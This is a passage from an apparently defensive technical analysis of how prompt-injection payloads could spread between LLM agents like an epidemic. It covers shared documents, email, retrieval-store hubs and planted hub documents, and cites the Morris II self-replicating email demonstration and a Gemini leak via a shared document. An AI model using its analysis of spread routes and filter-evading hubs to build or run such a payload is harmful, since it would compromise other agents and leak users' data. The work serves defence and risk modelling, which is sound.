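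Weighting the links can at least keep large resources from outweighing small ones. Price and colleagues compared three schemes. The first adds 1 to the link between two agents for every community they share. The second adds 1/(s − 1), where s is the community's size, so sharing a community of 5 adds 0.25 and sharing one of 5,000 adds about 0.0002. The third adds 1 divided by the number of pairs in the community, s(s − 1)/2, which gives every community the same total weight. They mostly used the second, reasoning plausibly that posting in the same small community is better evidence of a relationship.

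However, evidence of a relationship differs from a chance of infection. If the second scheme's weights stood for transmissibility, an affected agent would affect the same average number of others through a community of 5,000 as through one of 5. That might be right if each post reaches a fixed number of readers, but it would be quite wrong for an index that serves the same passage to everyone who searches for it. The scheme assumes that large resources are no more dangerous than small ones, so anyone using it to study contagion should first check how many agents read each item. No set of link weights can restore the dependence between readers in the board example.

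### Statistical backbones

A backbone is a projection that keeps only the links that pass some test. In a statistical backbone, two agents stay linked only if they share more resources than they would by chance. The chance level comes from a null model, a random version of the two-sided network that preserves some of its features. These are usually the number of resources each agent uses and the number of agents that use each resource, at least on average.

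Saracco and colleagues fit such a model to get a probability for every possible link between an agent and a resource. Multiplying two agents' probabilities for one resource gives the chance that they share it. Combining these chances over all resources gives the distribution of how many resources the pair would share at random. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that they would share at least as many as they actually do. The method keeps the link between the two agents if the p-value is low enough.

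For example, two agents that each use 10 of 1,000 equally popular resources share 0.1 resources on average. The chance that they share four or more is only about 4 in a million, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, so nearly 200 pairs would share that many by luck. The cut-off for counting a link must therefore allow for the number of pairs tested. Dividing the cut-off by that number is the strictest method, and often leaves very few links. Saracco and colleagues prefer to limit the expected proportion of false links among those kept, which allows some errors but finds more real links.

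*backbone* (Neal, 2022) provides software for several such methods, including one Neal introduced in 2014. Its example uses 105 US senators and 3,665 bills. Two senators who sponsor many bills will have some in common whatever their politics, so the test keeps a link only where the overlap is significantly larger than the null model predicts.

The true relationships in a network are usually unknown, so it is hard to check how well backbones recover them. Salamanos, Brughmans and Coscia (2026), in *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections*, generated artificial data with known relationships. They scored each method by how well it ranked true links above false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one of the two projections, a plain cut-off on link weight scored 0.115 and the best standard method scored 0.341. Their own method, which simulates how the links arose, scored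 0.485 with the right model of that process and 0.210 with a purely random one. Even the higher score was far from perfect, although the method had the advantage of data that matched its assumptions. They did not test Neal's method or that of Saracco and colleagues.

Backbones are designed to remove uninformative overlaps, but they can also remove the contacts most dangerous for contagion. If every agent in a company searches the same index, then under the null model any two of them are likely to share it, so sharing only that index does not produce a link. Yet this index may be the one resource through which a payload could reach the whole company. Backbones are better suited to finding agents that work together unusually closely, which would help someone decide where to divide permissions or where the assumption of random wiring is likely to fail.

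### When a projection is harmless

If all agents can both read and write to the resources they use, a projection still correctly shows which agents a payload could ever reach, because two agents are connected in the projection exactly when a chain of shared resources connects them. This set of agents is the worst case, in which every read and write succeeds.

The projection also gives the right chances when affected agents always write the payload and each reader responds to each copy independently. In the board example, a write probability of 1 and a read probability of 0.05 would give a 99.4% chance of at least one further case in both models. The projection gives the wrong chances when writing often fails, or when a filter in front of the resource blocks a payload for every reader at once.

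When each resource has only two users, reducing the network to agents alone loses little except timing, because a private channel between two agents already acts as a link. Ordinary email is close to this case if links run from each sender to the mailbox's owner. Linking the senders to each other would be a mistake, because they can't read each other's messages.

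## Email networks and the test for a heavy tail

Researchers measured email networks long before language-model agents read email, because computer viruses were spreading through them. In May 2000 the "I love you" worm infected more than 500,000 systems by mailing itself to the addresses it found on each one. Results differ on whether the number of correspondents per person, k, follows a power law. Some of the measurements can still be used to calculate a threshold, because the formula requires only the averages ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩.

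### Messages at Kiel University

Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, used mail server logs from Kiel University in Germany that recorded the sender and recipient of every message to or from a student account over 112 days. They linked two addresses if at least one message passed between them. The network had 59,912 addresses, of which 5,165 were student accounts, and a mean degree of 2.88. The share of addresses with degree k fell roughly as k^−1.81 over about a hundredfold range of k, and faster beyond that.

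An exponent below 2 is odd because, without the cutoff (the faster fall at the end), even the mean degree would grow without limit as the network grew. The theory of vanishing thresholds for exponents between 2 and 3 therefore doesn't carry over directly, and it is safer to work from the numbers.

Ebel and colleagues didn't publish ⟨k²⟩, but they did estimate how much clustering a random network with the same degrees would have:

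C′ = (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)² / (N⟨k⟩)

Here N is the number of addresses, and the estimate came to 0.0187. The term in the first brackets is the mean number of onward links, which is 1/T_c. Multiplying 0.0187 by N⟨k⟩ (about 172,500) and taking the square root gives about 57 onward links, so T_c is about 0.018. The paper's estimate of the typical path length in the same kind of random network supports this, since it implies about 60 onward links. A Poisson network with the same mean degree has a threshold of 1/2.88, or 0.35, which is about twenty times higher.

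On these figures, a payload that crossed one link in fifty could keep spreading. Gray Swan's success rate against Claude Opus 5 is close to that, but it overstates how often a payload would cross a link, because Gray Swan didn't require the model to pass anything on.

The threshold of 0.018 is also a rough estimate. The measured clustering coefficient was 0.156, about eight times the random estimate, so a payload would often arrive at people it had already reached, which makes the real threshold higher. But 91% of the addresses were outside the student accounts, and the logs show only their mail with students. The missing links could only help a payload spread, which would lower the threshold. The missing links also make the exponent hard to interpret because, as *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) points out, part of a power-law network doesn't follow an exact power law itself.

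Ebel and colleagues note in a footnote that they left out three addresses that had reached a large share of the students, giving service emails from the computer centre as an example. They reasoned that these addresses looked like hubs only because all the students used one server. Leaving them out may matter more than any of the points above. Without them, ⟨k²⟩ is about 166. A single address linked to all 5,165 students would add about 445 and lower the threshold to about 0.005.

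Such an address belongs in the calculation only if a person or agent reads the mail sent to it. An announcement address that nobody monitors can't catch a payload from a student, so it should be left out, though it may be a common source. A helpdesk agent should be included because it reads and answers mail from every student.

### Address books

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, objected that a record of past messages is only indirectly relevant to viruses, which usually spread to addresses in the user's address book. They collected address books from a university system with 27,841 users and dropped everyone who had not read mail in the past 90 days, which left 16,881. A link runs from one user to another if the first user's address book lists the second. They found address books for only 4,581 users. After they removed addresses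 outside the system, these books had 12.45 entries on average.

Neither direction showed a power law. The number of books in which a user appeared had an exponential distribution. The number of entries in a user's own book had a stretched exponential distribution, with a main factor of exp(−√k/4.18). This falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

The published figures give a threshold here too. The links are one-way, so the branching number is T⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩, where x is the number of address books that list a user and y is the number of entries in that user's own book. Newman and colleagues calculated that if the wiring were random, a fraction 0.000949 of links would have a matching link back. This fraction equals ⟨xy⟩/(N⟨x⟩). Multiplying it by the number of users, N = 16,881, gives ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩ ≈ 16, so the threshold is T ≈ 0.06.

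If x and y were unrelated, ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩ would equal the mean degree, 3.38, and the threshold would be 0.30. The actual threshold is five times lower because people with large address books also tend to appear in many other people's books (correlation 0.53). A network can therefore have a fairly low threshold without a power law.

As a worst case, Newman and colleagues assumed that a virus infects everyone it reaches. An epidemic would then infect about 9,100 users, or 54% of the network. Vaccinating users at random barely reduced this, but protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books made epidemics negligible. That 10% is about 1,700 people, more than a third of everyone who had an address book.

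### How a payload picks its recipients

The same people can form very different networks depending on how a virus looks for its next victim. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004), in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, compared the address-book network with three others:

| Network | Who can reach whom | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Nearly every computer in a corporation can contact every other | All about the same |
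| Shared administrator accounts | Machines on which the same person has administrator rights (382 machines, 518 users) | Four separate peaks |
| Address books | Users to the people in their address books | Moderately long tail |
| Email traffic | People in a corporate department who exchanged mail over four months | Moderately long tail |

Neither email network had a power-law degree distribution. To prevent an epidemic, defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10% of users in the address-book network, as before, but 87% in the email-traffic network. Balthrop and colleagues don't explain the second figure. The most likely reason is that members of one department email so many of each other that the remaining users stay connected even when the hubs are protected. Hubs lower the epidemic threshold, but an epidemic can also spread through a dense network that has none.

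Viruses used several of these networks. The "I love you" virus read address books, while Klez used recent correspondence. Balthrop and colleagues warned that if defenders learned to protect the hubs of one network, virus writers could switch to another. Switching is even easier when the payload is text, because changing "forward this to everyone in the address book" to "add this to your next reply" takes only a few words and produces quite a different network.

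An agent's mailbox also holds more addresses than its user's address book. *Personal Email Networks* built a network from the headers of one user's inbox by linking each sender to the other recipients of the same message. The network included people who had never written to that user and appeared only on a "To" or "Cc" line. An affected agent could write to any of them.

An address book with thirty entries can reach thousands of people if one entry is a popular mailing list. Zou, Towsley and Gong, in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email Worm*, criticised the address-book measurements for ignoring such lists. They examined more than 800,000 Yahoo groups, which ranged from 4 members to over 100,000. The group sizes had a heavy tail, and they concluded that the email network as a whole probably has one too.

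The conclusion is plausible, but it goes further than the data support. Zou and colleagues treated each list as a set of direct links between its members. This projection onto people can have a heavier tail than the list sizes. The projection also ignores who may post, and very few members can post to an announcement list. Calculating a threshold from the list sizes would require matching data on posting rights.

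### Legitimate mail and spam

Each of the two university studies covered one institution. Moradi, Olovsson and Tsigas (2010), in *Analyzing the Social Structure and Dynamics of E-mail and Spam*, captured a week of traffic on a backbone link of the Swedish University Network in March 2010. They built a network of about 6.1 million addresses and 10.9 million links from this traffic, including attempts that the receiving server rejected. They then used the SpamAssassin filter to separate delivered spam from legitimate mail.

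The full network did not follow a power law. The legitimate part, with about 510,000 addresses, appeared to follow one with an exponent of 2.4, while the spam did not. Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference to spammers' automated sending, which doesn't resemble social contact. They suggest that the Kiel data looked cleaner because they contained fewer spammers, or only mail that had been delivered.

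A spammer's address is an unusual hub for contagion because it writes to thousands of people and may read nothing. In the backbone data, 81% of addresses belonged to a single connected group if the direction of messages is ignored. When messages are followed only from sender to recipient, the largest group whose members could all reach one another held 0.68% of addresses (3.28% in legitimate mail). Part of that gap arises because the measured link carried a smaller share of the outgoing traffic than of the incoming, but an undirected count of correspondents would still badly overstate how far a payload could circulate.

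Mean degree also depends on the time window. In legitimate mail, it was between 1.48 and 1.77 on single days and 2.23 over the week. A payload that mails every stored address can use years of correspondence at once, but one that spreads only through ordinary messages is limited to the contacts the agent writes to before someone cleans it up. For a one-day infection of the second kind, the daily network is the better guide.

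### Fitting and testing a tail

Moradi and colleagues judged the shape of their distributions from plots with logarithmic axes, on which a power law is a straight line. This old method is unreliable. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, but a line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5. The estimate was too low because most degrees in the tail have no nodes and a few have one. Zero has no logarithm, so the empty degrees drop out of the plot, and the remaining points sit too high and flatten the line.

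A straight line is weak evidence of a power law, even when its slope is right. Samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal distribution (where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution all looked roughly straight on these axes.

Clauset and colleagues recommend fitting the exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For whole numbers, a good approximation is

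γ = 1 + n / Σ ln(k_i / (k_min − ½)),

where the sum runs over the n nodes with degree k_min or more. If the average logarithm is 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5. On the artificial data, the full maximum-likelihood method gave 2.49.

The fit uses a lower cutoff, k_min, because real distributions rarely follow a power law down to their smallest values. If the cutoff is too low, the fit includes nodes outside the tail, and if it is too high, the fit discards data from the tail. Clauset and colleagues try each possible value and keep the one that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve.

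This method yields an exponent for any data set, so the researcher then tests how well the power law fits. The researcher generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of these data sets with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A high p-value from a small sample is weak evidence for a power law, since the lognormal and exponential samples also passed the test at around 100 observations.

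Finally, a likelihood ratio test shows whether the data are more probable under the power law or an alternative distribution, and whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. Of 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test. The power law was clearly convincing against every alternative for only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

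The set of 4,581 address books was one of the 24. The best k_min was 57 entries, which left 196 books in the tail, about 4% of the total. The exponent was 3.5 ± 0.6, and the p-value was 0.16, so the test did not rule out a power law. But the power law could not be distinguished from a lognormal, a stretched exponential or a plain exponential, and a power law with a cutoff fitted significantly better than a pure one.

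So the same address books fit a stretched exponential over their whole range and are consistent with a power law in their top 4%. The margin of error for the power-law exponent runs from 2.9 to 4.1, which includes 3, the value that separates vanishing thresholds from ordinary ones. The test therefore can't show which kind of threshold theory predicts for this network, but the threshold of 0.06 doesn't depend on the test because it comes directly from the observed links.

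### What counts as a power law

Researchers have also disputed these labels for many other kinds of network. A network is "scale-free" if its degree distribution follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied these tests to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, social life and elsewhere. Only 4% met their strictest standard, which required, among other things, an exponent between 2 and 3 and a fit no worse than the alternatives. They classed 49% as not scale-free by any of their definitions. A lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases, and social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

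Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, replied to an earlier version that the test required an exact power law above some k_min, which is rare in nature. Such a law leaves no room for noise or for the mixture of processes that builds a real network. Even the standard model of a scale-free network, in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, doesn't produce exact power laws.

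They use a looser definition from statistics. The share of nodes with degree above k must equal ℓ(k)·k^−(γ−1), where ℓ(k) is any function that changes slowly enough at large k, such as a logarithm. The distribution can therefore take any shape at small and medium degrees. They apply three estimators of γ suited to this definition, and call a network power-law if all three estimates are below 5. In their collection, 49% of the undirected networks qualified. In 74% of the two-sided networks, at least one side qualified, which matters because a heavy tail on one side can be enough to lower the threshold.

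Nobody can test the looser definition because, as Voitalov and colleagues explain, it concerns what happens as k grows without limit, and a finite network shows only a finite range of k. In a sample of any given size, some distributions would appear to satisfy the definition when they do not, or the reverse. Researchers can at best check whether several estimators agree.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead draws smaller random samples of nodes from each network and checks whether their degree distributions change with sample size as a power law cut off by the network's finite size would. Many networks passed this check, and the paper interprets this as support for an underlying power law. A strict test on the original network could reject that power law because of the cutoff.

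These results can both be true, despite the papers' contrasting titles. Broido and Clauset show that exact power laws are a poor default assumption, and Voitalov and colleagues show that many networks have tails that approximately follow a power law. But neither classification is enough to determine whether an epidemic threshold vanishes. Under the looser standard, a network with an exponent of 4 counts as power-law, yet the usual formula for one-time infection gives it a positive threshold.

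### The second moment

In this model, T_c depends only on the mean degree ⟨k⟩ and the second moment ⟨k²⟩, which is the mean of the squared degrees. Two networks that share both values have the same threshold, even if one has a power-law degree distribution and the other a lognormal. Showing that the Kiel data are lognormal would therefore not raise the network's threshold. A lognormal with a mean of 2.88 and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of about 1.73 has the same second moment as the Kiel network, so it would also have a threshold of about 0.018.

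Whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal does matter for prediction. Suppose a company has measured a few thousand agents and wants to know what will happen with a few million. Under a pure power law with an exponent of 2.5, making the network a thousand times larger raises ⟨k²⟩ about tenfold and cuts the threshold to about a tenth. Under a lognormal with fixed parameters, ⟨k²⟩ levels off and the threshold stops changing. Both distributions may fit the data from the small network equally well. Asking what could limit the largest hub, such as a cap on recipients or on list membership, is then probably more useful than running another test.

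A few nodes can dominate the second moment. In the address-book data, the largest book had 333 entries and supplied about 4% of the sum of squared book sizes, so the second moment is fairly stable. In the Kiel data, a single service address linked to every student would have supplied over 70% of the corresponding sum. Anyone reporting a threshold for agents should therefore also report how much it changes when the largest few nodes are left out, and find out what those nodes do.

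### When an agent handles the inbox

These studies describe email handled by people between about 2002 and 2010, so their thresholds don't automatically apply to agents. The formulas still show which changes in behaviour would matter.

People ignore much of their mail. The simulation by Zou and colleagues gives each user a probability of opening an infected attachment, and sets it to 1 for users whose mail software runs the worm automatically. An agent that processes every incoming message is similarly exposed, though a resistant model will still rarely act on the payload.

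Agents may also read their mail faster than people do. With a branching number of 1.5, one case leads to over 3,000 new cases in the 20th generation. Reaching that point takes ten days if readers check their mail twice a day, but 20 minutes if agents check every minute. Reading speed doesn't appear in the threshold directly, but it affects T because a faster agent sends more messages before someone notices that it is affected.

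Mail from strangers mostly affects how outbreaks start. An agent that only files messages or summarises them for its user may catch a payload from a stranger without passing it to any other agent.

An automatic reply to the sender alone doesn't spread the payload, because the sender is already affected. The payload can spread if the agent replies to everyone on the "Cc" line, or if the payload stays in the agent's memory and gets into replies to later messages. In the second case, it passes to whoever writes to the agent next, against the direction of the incoming mail.

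Reversing every link in a one-way network swaps x and y for every node, which leaves ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩ and the threshold unchanged but changes which nodes do the spreading. A support address that receives messages from thousands of customers' agents and rarely starts a conversation would rarely pass on a payload that spreads through new messages, but it would be the largest hub in the network for one that spreads through replies. The large number of senders would not reduce the risk on each link, because an automatic system answers everyone.

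Team mailboxes multiply the readers of each message. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 mailboxes, 990 have 20 senders and one reader each, and ten are team mailboxes with 500 senders and ten reading agents each. The team mailboxes are 1% of the mailboxes but receive a fifth of all sender links. A randomly chosen sender link leads to 2.8 readers on average, compared with one if every mailbox had a single reader. Much of this increase disappears if the software assigns each message to one agent in the team instead of showing it to all ten.

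A rate limit would work however a payload picks its recipients. Balthrop and colleagues proposed "throttling", which limits how fast a computer can make new connections. The Nimda worm tried to reach about 400 new web servers a second, when normal use needed about one. A limit of one per second would therefore have slowed the worm by a factor of 400 while hardly affecting legitimate traffic. For mail agents, the limit would have to cover familiar correspondents as well as new ones, since a payload can also spread among people who already know each other.

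Suppose an agent may write to at most 20 different addresses a day and operators clean up an affected agent within two days. An affected agent can then reach at most 40 others before cleanup. If each of those has a 2% chance of being affected, the branching number is at most 0.8, however many addresses the mailbox contains. The limit would be inconvenient for a busy support agent, but it would also reduce spread most there. If a company adds its mail to a search index, a message can still reach agents it was never sent to, because the limit covers only sending.

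## Retrieval stores and the documents that many queries return

Once a company's mail is in a retrieval store, an agent's own queries determine which messages enter its context.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) describes the usual steps of retrieval. Software splits documents into chunks of about 100 to 1,000 tokens, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When an agent makes a query, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software compares it with the stored vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and adds the k most similar chunks to the agent's context.

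An agent may have permission to search 100,000 chunks, but with k = 10 each query returns only ten. A payload in one chunk can affect the agent only if a query returns that chunk. The chance of this is one factor in the read probability, T_r. From here on, "document" means whatever unit the store returns.

### Counting the queries that return a document

The k-occurrence of a document, N_k, is the number of queries that return it among the top k results. A document in the top ten for 30 of 1,000 queries has an N₁₀ of 30.

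Every query returns exactly k documents, so the k-occurrences of all documents add up to k times the number of queries. For a given number of queries, one document can be returned more often only if others are returned less often. If 1,000 agents each make 50 queries a day in a store of 100,000 documents, with k = 10, the store returns 500,000 results a day, an average of five per document.

### Why hubs form

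Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović showed in *Hubs in Space* (2010) that in high-dimensional spaces a few items become near neighbours of very many others, which they called hubness. In one experiment they drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always five, but the right tail of the distribution of counts grew longer as dimensions were added. Its skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.118 in 3 dimensions to 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. In 100 dimensions, some points were among the five nearest neighbours of several hundred others.

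Distances in the same kind of data help explain this. In three dimensions, a typical point is about 1.6 units from the centre of the data and about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. In 100 dimensions, it is about 10 units from the centre and 11 from its nearest neighbour, so a point at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Hardly any points lie there, but some are a little closer to the centre than most, which makes them closer to nearly everything else. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, the advantage of being closer to the centre eventually grows with the number of dimensions.

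Real collections form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centres of these clusters. Across 50 real data sets, hubness correlated more strongly with the number of directions in which the data really varied (0.80) than with the number of entries in each vector (0.62). A store whose vectors have more entries therefore doesn't necessarily have stronger hubs.

The tails of the counts in the random data fitted a lognormal distribution, so hubness is not evidence of a power law or of a threshold that vanishes as the store grows.

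### Hubs in text collections

*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured hubness with 100,000 web passages, 6,980 queries and k = 10. It compared ways of pooling, the step that combines a passage's token vectors into one. The first row below was calculated for comparison, assuming each query picks ten passages at random.

| Model and pooling | Skewness of N₁₀ | Passages never retrieved |
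|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.2 | 50% |
| HyTE-FH, new pooling method | 17.0 | 61.6% |
| EucBERT, average of the tokens | 71.3 | 74.3% |
| HyTE-FH, vector of one special token | 141.4 | 97.45% |

In the last row, about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places. But these were research models, and Madhu and colleagues included that pooling method to show how badly it can fail. The first column of figures is more informative than the second because half the passages would go unread even without hubs.

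Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, found much weaker hubs when they used a publicly available embedding model on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents. Among the 1% of documents returned by the most queries, the median document was in the top ten for 0.11% of test queries, and the 99th percentile was 0.29%. These rates are about 11 and 29 times the average of 0.01%. By chance alone, the median of such a group would be about four times the average.

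Pathak and Sharma found that passages from glossaries and overviews were no more hub-like than random ones, so a company would have to count retrievals to find its hubs. It can partly identify them before anyone runs a query, since *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that the geometry of the vectors predicts which documents will be hard to retrieve.

An attacker can also plant a document designed to be a hub, and such documents usually stand out. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, scored a million ordinary web passages for hub-like behaviour. The 99th percentile was 2.3 and no passage reached 10, while planted hubs in their other tests scored 13 to 17. The tests with planted hubs used collections of only about 5,000 items, some of them images, so the gap might differ within a single large store.

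Pathak and Sharma instead check each document before it enters the store. Their filter caught most planted hubs and flagged only about 1% of random documents, but it also flagged 86% of natural hubs. That would be a nuisance when looking for attackers, but it is less of a drawback for limiting contagion, because a natural hub that picks up a payload is dangerous too.

### Normalisation, hybrid search and reranking

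Scaling every vector to the same length removes much of the hubness in random data. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), this scaling cut the skewness for normally distributed points from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension shown. When the index compared vectors by cosine, which ignores length, *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found no dramatic skew in how often searches visited each item, even with 1,536 dimensions.

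Text embeddings still produce some hubs, or documents that many queries return, when all the vectors are scaled to the same length, as Pathak and Sharma's were. This is probably because text vectors tend to share a general direction, and documents close to that direction are similar to more queries.

Other methods adjust the similarity scores so that no item dominates. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that one of them substantially lowered skewness in searches that match text with images or videos. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that, for text stores with planted hubs, such methods either significantly reduced retrieval accuracy or gave limited protection.

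Many deployed systems don't rely on vectors alone. According to *The Fusion Tax* (2026), most current search software recommends hybrid search, which merges a vector ranking with a keyword ranking. Habler and colleagues point out that a hub in one ranking may not be a hub in the other. Hybrid search should therefore weaken vector hubs, although keyword search has its own hubs.

*T-Retrievability* (Chang, Meng and Ganguly, 2025) compared keyword and vector search using 101,093 real queries and 8.8 million passages. It scored each passage by how often and how high it ranked in the top 100 results, then measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all passages score the same and close to 1 when a few have nearly all of the total score. The coefficient was 0.473 for keyword search and 0.399 for vector search. Reranking, in which a slower model reorders the first results, lowered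 the coefficient for keyword search to between 0.443 and 0.447.

These figures probably understate both the inequality and the effect of reranking. Picking passages at random would give a coefficient of at least 0.49 over the whole collection, so the calculation must have left out passages that no query returned. The rerankers only reordered the top 100 passages, so the same passages counted before and after. An agent that reads only the top ten could see quite different documents after reranking.

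### Who can write to a store

How far a payload can travel also depends on whose agents search the store and whose text gets into it.

| Store | Agents that search it | Who adds text |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Usually one | The user, anyone who emails the user, and the user's agent when it saves memories |
| Team | The team's agents | Team members, systems that import mail and tickets, and the team's agents |
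| Company-wide | Any agent with permission | Staff, automatic imports from many departments, and any agent whose output the company indexes |

When a store automatically imports tickets or mail, outsiders who can't read it can still write to it. Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration by Noma Security in which a single shared Google Doc, which no agent had passed on, made Google's Gemini search leak months of private emails and documents.

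A personal store has only one reader, so hubness can only raise the chance that this agent reads the payload and how often it does. To reach anyone else, the payload has to leave by another channel, usually mail. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that retrieves documents from its user's mailbox or Google Drive when it drafts a reply. If the user approves each draft, they may notice the payload, but a fully autonomous assistant sends replies without that review.

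In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a text that copies itself between email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study. The assistants automatically stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing new ones, so a message could pass from one personal store to the next. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers ran the study in a controlled setting with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, so it is not evidence of a worm on public email.

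That is about 100 messages per employee. If an assistant retrieves ten messages from a store of that size for each draft, an average message appears in one draft in ten. In a mailbox of 50,000 messages, it would appear in one draft in 5,000. A payload may be more similar to later queries than an average message is, but its success in a small store is still weak evidence that it would succeed in a large one.

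### Whether many readers are enough

Team and company-wide stores can spread a payload without mail if affected agents write it back into the store. If each affected agent adds m documents containing the payload, r agents retrieve each document before someone removes it, and each of those agents has a chance q of becoming affected and passing the payload on, then the branching number through the store is m × r × q.

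Only documents written by agents count towards r, just as only resources that agents can write to count towards ⟨wr⟩.

In the store with 1,000 agents and 100,000 documents, an average document reaches about ten agents in two days. If m is 3 and q is 2%, the branching number is 3 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.6, and the payload dies out. Hubness doesn't change the branching number if agents' documents are no more likely than others to become hubs, because the average number of readings is fixed. Most copies then reach fewer than ten agents, and a few reach many more. But if every copy were as popular as Pathak and Sharma's median hub, each would reach about 104 agents and the branching number would be about 6.

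The quantity to measure is how often queries return agent-written documents compared with other documents. Queries could return agents' documents more often than average, since an agent's notes often restate the question it was working on and may resemble the next agent's query.

Copies of a payload might also share the feature that made the first one a hub, but copies with nearly the same vector are returned for nearly the same queries and compete for the same ten places. Three of them may therefore reach few more agents than one does, which would make the figure of 6 too high. This doesn't account for whether reading several copies at once is more persuasive. To keep reaching new agents, the payload has to spread to documents on different subjects.

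How long a document stays in the store can matter as much as its hubness. If queries are independent, one of Pathak and Sharma's strongest natural hubs would reach about 135 of the 1,000 agents on its first day, compared with 5 for an average document. After 20 days, if nobody removed either document, the hub would have reached about 945 agents and the average document about 95.

The surest way to stop spread through a store is to keep agents' writing out of the shared index, but then agents can't learn from one another's work. A company could instead split the store into 100 team stores, each with 1,000 documents and ten agents. An average document would still be read five times a day, because each store would get fewer queries but also have fewer documents to return. Over 20 days, those readings would come from the same ten agents instead of about 95 different ones.

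How much the split lowers the branching number depends on how repeated readings are modelled. If an agent that ignores a payload once always ignores it, the split cuts the branching number roughly tenfold. If each reading carries an independent 2% chance of infection, the branching number falls by only about a tenth, because each agent reads the document about ten times. In both cases the outbreak stays within one team unless an agent works for two teams or sends the payload out by mail.

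## Shared documents as group contacts

If three agents paste the same payload into a design document, a fourth agent that opens it encounters the payload three times. The two-sided formulas count this as one exposure. But each extra copy might have a separate chance of working, or several copies together might convince an agent that would have ignored one.

Hypergraphs are the usual way to model group contacts. A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can join any number of nodes, so one hyperedge can join all the users of a document, channel or folder. This holds the same information as a two-sided network of who uses what, but hypergraph models add a rule for how an agent's risk depends on the number of affected users in each group.

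The rule adds nothing beyond pairwise links if each affected user acts independently, so that the infection rate is proportional to the number of affected users. Higham and de Kergorlay (2021), in *Epidemics on Hypergraphs*, point out that the group model is then equivalent to a virus spreading over links between every pair of users. This pairwise network is a projection in which each link is weighted by the number of documents the two users share.

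### One document under three rules

Suppose 20 agents share a document, and each of them reads it once a day and can write to it. Under independent exposure, each affected author has a separate 10% chance of affecting each reader, so i affected authors give a daily risk of 1 − 0.9^i. Under saturation, the risk is 10% however many authors there are. Under reinforcement, it is zero with one affected author and 10% with two or more. The average number of new cases in a day is then:

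| Affected authors | Independent exposure | Saturation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A test with one affected author can't distinguish independent exposure from saturation, but the two have quite different consequences for cleanup. Under independent exposure, removing nine of ten authors' copies cuts a reader's daily risk from 65% to 10%. Under saturation, removing copies doesn't reduce the risk until the last one is gone. Under reinforcement, removing all but one copy is enough.

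Now suppose that operators have a 50% chance each day of cleaning up any given affected agent, and that they delete its copies when they do. Agents can be affected again later. The outbreak levels off when new cases balance clean-ups:

| Users of the document | Independent exposure | Saturation | Reinforcement, starting from several authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |
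| 20 | About 12 affected | About 3 | About 3 |
| 200 | About 133 affected | About 33 | About 33 |

With only three agents affected, the outbreak will soon end by chance. In the 20-user document, this takes roughly 40 days under saturation and 10 under reinforcement. In the 200-user document, an outbreak practically never ends by chance. A large document can therefore sustain an outbreak by itself under any of the three rules, although under reinforcement a single affected author can never start one.

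### Saturation

Bodó, Katona and Simon (2015), in *SIS epidemic propagation on hypergraphs*, introduced a model with a saturating rule. An unaffected node becomes infected at the rate

τ Σ f(k_h), with f(x) = min(x, c),

where the sum runs over the groups the node belongs to, k_h is the number of infected members in group h, and τ is the rate for one infected member. The risk from a group rises with each infected member up to c of them and then stays flat.

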